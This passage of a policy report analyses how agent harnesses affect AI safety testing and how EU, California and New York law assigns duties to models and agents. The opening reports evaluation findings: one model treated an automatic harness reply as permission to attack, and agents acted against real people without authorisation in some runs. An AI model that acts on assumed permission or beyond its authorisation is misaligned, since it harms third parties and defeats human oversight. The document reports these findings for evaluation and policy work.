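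The result also depended on the harness's automatic replies. Astra often asked for permission before it attacked, which neither older model ever did. AISI's harness replied by telling it to use its best judgement, and Astra sometimes treated this as approval, even when it noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic. A human user might have refused permission. AISI considered the main limitation to be that the model may have behaved differently because it noticed signs of a simulation.

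Testing without safeguards has its own risks. In a separate evaluation, AISI found that agents with live internet access had acted against real people and organisations without authorisation in 10 of 122 runs. Most of these actions came from Anthropic's Mythos 5, but two involved GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI had disabled that model's classifiers "to measure underlying capability", according to OpenAI.

### The case against a neutral harness

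Evaluators can remove a model's safeguards, but they can't test it without any harness, because it needs one to act. A model that learned its behaviour in Codex may also behave differently in a test harness. Bolin told Turing Post that his team works with OpenAI's researchers to make sure the tools it ships are used in training, so that the model is already trained to use them. A neutral harness may therefore put the model in situations it never trained for, and the test could overstate or understate the risk.

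Testing a model outside its usual harness could make its risk look too low or too high. A dangerous model might seem harmless if it wrote mostly malformed tool calls, as some of Kim and colleagues' models did when their tools changed, because few of its actions would run. A model that had learned to stop when Auto-review refuses a command might, in a bare terminal, seem more dangerous than it is because nothing would refuse its commands.

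OpenAI's Astra system card directly measures how much one part of the harness can affect safety. OpenAI gave four models tasks in email, browsers, sales software and other workplace applications, with ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions meant to cause mistakes. Each model did the tasks with and without a confirmation policy, which is instructions about when to stop and ask the user. Users get the policy by default. The rates are the share of runs with a harmful outcome, such as an unauthorised purchase or a data leak.

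| Model | Without the policy | With the policy | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.7% | 7.2% | −12.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 13.5% | 5.7% | −7.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.8% | 8.0% | −10.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3.4% | 3.0% | −0.4 |

Sol caused more than twice as much harm without the policy as it did in its default setup, which includes the policy. Testing it without the policy would therefore overstate the harm in the default setup, while testing it with the policy would understate the likely harm in a customer's harness that lacks such instructions. For Astra, the policy made little difference.

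The Astra row weakens the objection a little. OpenAI trained Astra to be careful and to follow a confirmation policy in its instructions, but the model was almost as careful without the policy. Its caution seems to be a general habit that doesn't depend on the prompt. However, the rates come without margins of error, and removing one set of instructions is a much smaller change than moving to another company's harness with different tools. OpenAI also designed the tests and the training.

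The same card reports a test in the native harness. OpenAI replayed more than 54,000 of its employees' Codex tasks with Astra in place of Sol, and Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour. This is close to the right test of how Codex will behave inside OpenAI, but the company warns that it is a less direct guide to outside use, where the tasks are different.

The objection is strongest for behaviour, meaning what a model does when nobody is trying to misuse it. It is weaker for capability, because elicitation means trying every promising harness, and the native one should be among the first. A neutral harness alone is not enough to test either. Attackers have no reason to use one and customers usually don't get one, so its main use in safety testing is to compare successive models under the same conditions.

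If a developer both ships a model in a product and sells it through an API, a reasonable minimum would be to run the same behavioural tests in the native harness, a bare harness and a popular third-party harness, each with the server-side classifiers on and off, for six configurations in total. If the model behaved well in its native harness but badly in the others with the classifiers on, API customers would need to know, because they would be running it in those other harnesses.

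## Do laws regulate the model or the agent?

Evaluators can choose whether to test a model or an agent, but a law has to assign duties to someone. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, gives some duties to companies that supply models and others to companies that supply products built on them. California and New York have passed laws aimed at the developers of the most powerful models. None of these laws has a category for harnesses, so lawyers have to work out how the laws apply to them.

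### What turns a model into a system

Article 3(1) of the AI Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that works with some degree of autonomy, may adapt after release, and infers from its input how to generate outputs that can "influence physical or virtual environments". Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI Agents Under EU Law* that an agent meets every part of this definition.

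Article 3(63) of the EU AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many kinds of product. The definition applies regardless of how the company sells the model.

Under Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, a model is an essential component of an AI system but becomes a system only when somebody adds further components, such as a user interface. The recital sets no minimum for how much software that takes, so even the short program behind a chat window may be enough. In the notation of the agent loop, m alone is a model and the pair (m, h) is a system.

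The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* states that agents have no separate legal category. An agent will typically contain at least one general-purpose model and will usually count as an AI system because it has an interface, so the rules for models and for systems both apply. The Commission describes its views as "only preliminary" and has invited bids for work on evaluating the safety and security of agents. *AI agents covered by EU rules ‘mainly’ as general-purpose AI systems* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, gave a similar answer in April 2026 and said that the Commission's AI Office, which enforces the model rules, was still assessing the new risks.

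The two sets of duties are very different:

- **Model duties.** The provider of a general-purpose model must document it, publish a summary of the training data and have a copyright policy. If the model poses "systemic risk", the provider must also evaluate it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Act presumes such risk when training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic steps of computer arithmetic.
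- **System duties.** These depend mostly on what the product is for. In Nannini and colleagues' table of common agents, one that screens job applicants is high-risk and has to meet the Act's strictest requirements. A coding agent mainly has to meet transparency rules, even if it runs the same model.

The transparency rules already affect how people design harnesses. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) reports that Commission guidelines from July 2026 require an agent to disclose that it is artificial and on whose behalf it is acting. If the agent is reasonably likely to deal with people, its provider must design it to do this by default. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027 for sensitive uses such as recruitment and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

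The harness can also affect which duties a model's developer has. The Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk even if its training used less than 10²⁵ FLOP, and it says that the model's autonomy or its use of tools, which requires a harness, can be decisive.

### How the Code of Practice reaches the harness

Providers can show that they meet the model duties by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025. The Code is voluntary, and the European Commission says it adds no obligations beyond those in the Act. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part on models with systemic risk.

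The chapter's opening principles limit it to such models "and not AI systems". But the same paragraph commits signatories to consider, as far as they can reasonably foresee, the system architecture, other software that may contain the model, and the computing power available when the model runs. The stated reason is that these can change a model's effects, for example by making safeguards work better or worse.

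The chapter's glossary also defines "model" more broadly than a single checkpoint. One model may have many versions, including "versions with access to different tools" and versions with different safeguards. The same weights with and without a web browser would therefore be two versions of one model, even though the browser is part of the harness. When signatories assess systemic risk, they generally have to consider all the versions that contribute to it, including the most advanced ones, those same versions with few or no safeguards, and the widely used ones.

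The clearest commitment about harnesses is in Appendix 3.2, on elicitation. Signatories promise to use state-of-the-art methods to draw out a model's abilities, such as adapting the scaffolding, tools and computing power, writing better prompts and fine-tuning. They must at least:

- match the elicitation that people trying to misuse the model could achieve; and
- match the way people are expected to use it, with "equivalent scaffolding and/or tool access".

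For the second of these, signatories consider the products they plan or are considering for the model. They also consider products they know to contain similar models, unless they can rule out a similar use of their own model. A developer that ships its model in its own harness therefore can't rely only on tests in a neutral harness. It also has to consider other companies' harnesses that it knows of, but the appendix doesn't specify how many. A developer could reasonably argue that two or three popular harnesses are enough.

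Other measures require information about the harness. Signatories give the AI Office the model's system prompt and a comparison of the risks with safeguards in place and the risks with the model fully elicited. If they sell products that contain their own model, they must monitor it inside those products. They also keep a description of how software components fit together in systems that use the model, but only "insofar as the Signatory is aware of such information". A developer will usually know this about its own harness but may know very little about a customer's.

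### Can a new harness alone trigger a reassessment?

A change to the harness can require a new risk assessment if it is significant enough, even when the model's weights stay the same. Under Measure 7.6, signatories must update their report on a model, and repeat the full risk assessment behind it, when they have reasonable grounds to believe that their case for accepting the risk "has been materially undermined". One example is a material change in the model's capabilities, tendencies or affordances (what its surroundings let it do). This can come from further post-training, which changes the weights, or from additional tools or more computing power at run time, which do not. Another example is a material change in how people use the model or integrate it into AI systems.

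Suppose a developer tests a model's hacking ability in a harness that discards the model's private reasoning after every step, and accepts the risk based on the results. It then ships a harness that retains the reasoning and uses compaction. On ARC-AGI-3, the same kind of change greatly raised GPT-6 Astra's score. A similar jump in a hacking test would undermine the developer's case for accepting the risk, even though the weights had not changed, whereas a harness change like renaming a menu would not.

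The deadline is less clear. If the developer makes a "deliberate change to a model", it has to finish the reassessment before customers get the change. In other cases it has a "reasonable amount of time" after becoming aware of the problem. Adding a tool probably counts as a change to the model, since the glossary treats a version with different tools as a version of the model. It is harder to argue that a new rule for when the agent stops changes the model, even if the rule lets the agent work ten times as long.

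Developers also make the first judgement about which changes are material, and a harness may change every week. The Code has two partial remedies. Signatories run lighter tests at trigger points they choose, which may depend on time, computing power or affordances. A careful developer could include major harness releases as trigger points. Signatories must also update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months. They can skip an update if the model's capabilities, tendencies and affordances have not changed, if a more capable model is less than a month away, or if the model is at least as safe as one they have already assessed.

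### One supervisor for the model and its product

Article 75 comes closest of any part of the AI Act to treating a model and its native harness as a unit. The original version, reproduced in SpringLex's *Article 75 Mutual assistance, market surveillance and control of general-purpose AI systems* (2024), let the AI Office monitor an AI system if the same provider had developed both the system and the general-purpose model in it. The Omnibus strengthened this power from 27 July 2026 by making the AI Office "exclusively competent" for such systems, as the European Commission's *Article 75* (2026) shows, so national authorities no longer supervise them. The rule now also applies when the model and the system come from different companies in the same group.

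The preamble to the Omnibus cites coherence as a reason, since the Commission already had sole responsibility for the models. Exceptions apply to products under EU safety legislation, critical infrastructure, the courts, and systems provided by police, border authorities and financial institutions. National authorities still supervise the businesses that use these systems, unless a business belongs to the provider's corporate group.

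Article 75 affects who supervises the agent, but a company that sells its own model in its own harness still has to meet one set of rules for the model and another for the system. Article 75 also depends on ownership rather than joint training. It applies when a company ships its model in its own harness, even if the harness had no part in the training. It doesn't bring the two under one supervisor when a developer trains its model inside another company's harness, as Song and colleagues did with a Qwen model and Claude Code.

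When the model and the system have separate providers, a national authority that can't get the information it needs about the model can ask the AI Office, which has 30 days to supply whatever it considers relevant. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the Commission can demand access to a model's weights, source code and hosting infrastructure when it evaluates the model. It can also demand the means to "inspect and modify the system state during interaction with the model". The system state presumably includes the compaction and stored reasoning on the developer's servers.

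### Who becomes the provider of a modified model?

A company that changes somebody else's model may take on a model provider's duties under the EU's AI Act. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (18 July 2025) explain when. The Commission's page for them listed no later version in May 2026. The guidelines aren't binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

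PYMNTS quotes the basic test, which is whether the modification causes "a significant change in the model's generality, capabilities, or systemic risk". To make that easier to apply, the guidelines use a share of training compute. If the original model took C to train and the modification takes C′, the modifier generally becomes a provider when

C′ / C > 1/3

If a modifier doesn't know the original model's training compute and can't estimate it, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP (about 3.3 × 10²⁴) for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ FLOP for any other, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27*. A modifier who exceeds the threshold has to document only the modification and any new training data.

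Writing a harness takes no training compute, so C′ is zero. On the current text, harness work alone almost certainly doesn't count as modifying the model. A regulator could still try to rely on the basic test, because Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) notes that the compute share is only an "indicative criterion". If a harness raised a model's score on a hacking test from 10% to 90%, that would look like a significant change in capabilities. But the basic test covers only modifications of the model, and recital 97 places interfaces and similar software in the system. The European Commission also says that modifiers become providers only in exceptional cases, "specifically when" they use more than a third of the original compute.

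Compute used to train a model inside a harness does count. Cognition, for example, would have to add up the compute it used to train an open model by reinforcement learning in its own harness. Recital 111 of the Act includes computation meant to improve a model before release, such as fine-tuning and generating synthetic data. Rollouts therefore probably count too, although they are produced by running the model.

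The compute share is a poor measure of how much a modification adds to a model's abilities. In Davidson and colleagues' Toolformer example, the fine-tuning that greatly improved the model used about 0.1% of the original compute, over 300 times below the legal threshold. The Commission set the threshold high so that companies could adapt models without taking on a large developer's paperwork. But this means that some of the people who raise a model's abilities most take on no new model duties.

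Orrick explains that the threshold applies only to outsiders, and that later changes by the original developer, whatever their size, belong to the same model's lifecycle. If the developer spent months on extra reinforcement learning in a new harness, the law would still treat the result as the same model, even though its weights had changed. The Code partly makes up for this because further post-training can trigger a new assessment.

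### California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, mostly regulates developers. It defines a foundation model as an AI model trained on a broad data set, designed for generality of output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. A frontier model is a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

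The statute counts compute from the original training run and from any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer toward its compute threshold. Compute spent on training a model in its native harness therefore counts, but engineering work on the harness doesn't. A company is a frontier developer only if it has itself used, or intends to use, that much compute, so one that buys a model and builds a harness around it is not covered.

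California's wording is looser than the EU's in one respect. It defines an "artificial intelligence model" as a machine-based *system* that infers from its input how to generate outputs, much as the EU defines an AI system. This is only weak support for treating a whole agent as a model, because the definitions of foundation and frontier models depend on training, and only the weights are trained.

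A harness could still matter under SB 53 after the model's release. Developers must publish a transparency report before they deploy a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The largest developers must also explain in their safety frameworks how they decide when a modification is substantial. The developer therefore makes the first decision on whether a new harness counts as a substantial modification, as it does under the EU's Code.

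The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a compute cost above $100 million, and some cheaper models distilled from them (trained to imitate their outputs). Amendments agreed with the governor then moved the act closer to California's law. Both laws attach their duties to the model and its developer.

### Three firms

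The differences between these rules are easier to see with three firms that sell coding agents in the EU. Firm A sells its own model in its own harness, as OpenAI does with Codex. Firm B puts its own harness on a model it buys from another company. Firm C sells a harness that lets users choose among many companies' models.

| | Firm A | Firm B | Firm C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the EU model duties? | Firm A | The model's developer | Each model's developer |
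| Who has the EU system duties? | Firm A | Firm B | Firm C if it offers a working product; otherwise perhaps the business that connects a model |
| Who supervises the system's provider? | The AI Office, with some exceptions | A national authority | A national authority, unless the model comes from Firm C's own group |
| Who is covered by SB 53? | Firm A, if its model passes 10²⁶ operations | Only the model's developer, if its model does | Only each developer whose model does |

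Firm A can't avoid the duties that apply to models by selling only the finished agent. According to the Commission, a company places a model on the market even if it supplies the model only inside an application. Firm A would still need documentation for the model even if it believed that its model and harness had become one thing.

Firm B has to check its supplier's terms. Normally, the supplier keeps the model duties and the company that builds the product takes on the system duties, as PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* describes. But if the supplier has explicitly excluded use in the EU, Firm B also becomes the model's provider, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* explains.

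Firm B also has a right to information that could reduce mismatches between the model and the harness. A model's provider must tell companies that build on it about the model's input and output formats, integration requirements and necessary tools. But the Commission's list of required information doesn't include the tool formats used in training, which Ronacher had to guess at when Claude's edit calls failed in Pi.

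Firm C's position is the least certain. A harness with no model attached infers nothing, so it probably isn't an AI system when a user downloads it. It becomes part of one when the user connects a model. A business that connects a model and runs the result under its own name may itself be the provider. If Firm C also makes one of the models on its list, then under Article 75 the AI Office could supervise the harness when it runs that model, and a national authority could supervise it when it runs another. Article 75 has no rule on who supervises a product that offers both.

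Suppose each firm adds a tool that lets its agent log in to remote computers. If Firm A has signed the Code and its model poses systemic risk, it must consider whether the tool undermines its risk assessment, and it probably has to finish any new assessment before release. Firm B has no such duty, but its supplier does, though only after learning that the use of its model has changed materially. Firm C's users could combine the tool with a dozen models, and each model's developer would have to learn of the change before its own duty applied. The same tool could therefore get a full safety assessment at one firm and none at the others, even if their agents used the same model.

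All three firms also need to be careful how they describe their products. Under the Commission's draft guidance of May 2026, as Mayer Brown summarises it, a product counts as high-risk if its provider presents it as broadly applicable and doesn't rule out high-risk uses. A coding agent advertised for "any office task" could therefore have to meet the rules for recruitment software.

### Where should oversight sit?

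Some lawyers think the agent deserves more attention than the model. Nannini and colleagues argue that the laws that apply to an agent depend on the field it works in, its external actions and the people whose rights it affects. They conclude that a provider's basic task is to list the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and affected people. They also want providers to limit an agent's permissions with controls outside the model.

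The safety tests provide good evidence for this. OpenAI's confirmation policy, which is part of the harness, more than halved GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of harmful outcomes. Whoever writes the harness can add such a policy, but a model developer that sells API access can't make sure its customers do. A company that connects an agent to its payment system also knows much more about what could go wrong there than the model's developer does.

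Nannini and colleagues argue that a high-risk agent can't currently satisfy the AI Act's essential requirements if its behaviour drifts in ways its provider can't trace. A provider that pins its model version, records every rollout and tests each harness release would be in a better position because it could trace more of the drift, though it can't pin a model that its supplier replaces without notice.

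The case for placing duties on models starts with how few companies a regulator would have to supervise. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter assumed that it would apply to about 5 to 15 companies, few enough for a regulator to get to know. Anyone can write a harness, and people who want to misuse a model won't register theirs. A developer that keeps its weights private can also act on every harness at once, by changing the model, adding a classifier on its servers or cutting off access. In urgent cases, the Commission can also act through the model, by stopping it from being made available during an investigation.

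Both parts of that argument could weaken. The same experts warned that the 10²⁵ threshold may soon cover hundreds of models, and asked the Commission to raise it or add other criteria. A developer also loses control over access to its model once it publishes the weights. A developer that keeps that control has power over companies whose harnesses compete with its own, so regulators should be wary of relying on the developer to police those companies.

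Whether to regulate the model or the agent should depend on the risk. Rules against misuse have to start with the model and require tests in strong harnesses. The company that assembled an agent should be responsible for the product's mistakes in ordinary use, because it chose the tools and permissions. The AI Act already divides the duties roughly this way. If all oversight moved to the agent, the model's developer would have no duty to find out what other people could do with the weights.

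As Firm B's new tool shows, the weak point is that a company can greatly increase what a bought model can do without training it, and it's possible that neither the company nor the model's developer then has to test the result. Counting a harness as a modification of the model would be a clumsy remedy, because thousands of small firms would have to ask whether they had become model providers. A lighter remedy would be to require harness companies to tell the model's developer when their software gives the model a dangerous ability that the developer's published tests didn't find. The Code already commits developers to helping downstream companies report serious incidents, but those reports come after the harm has happened.
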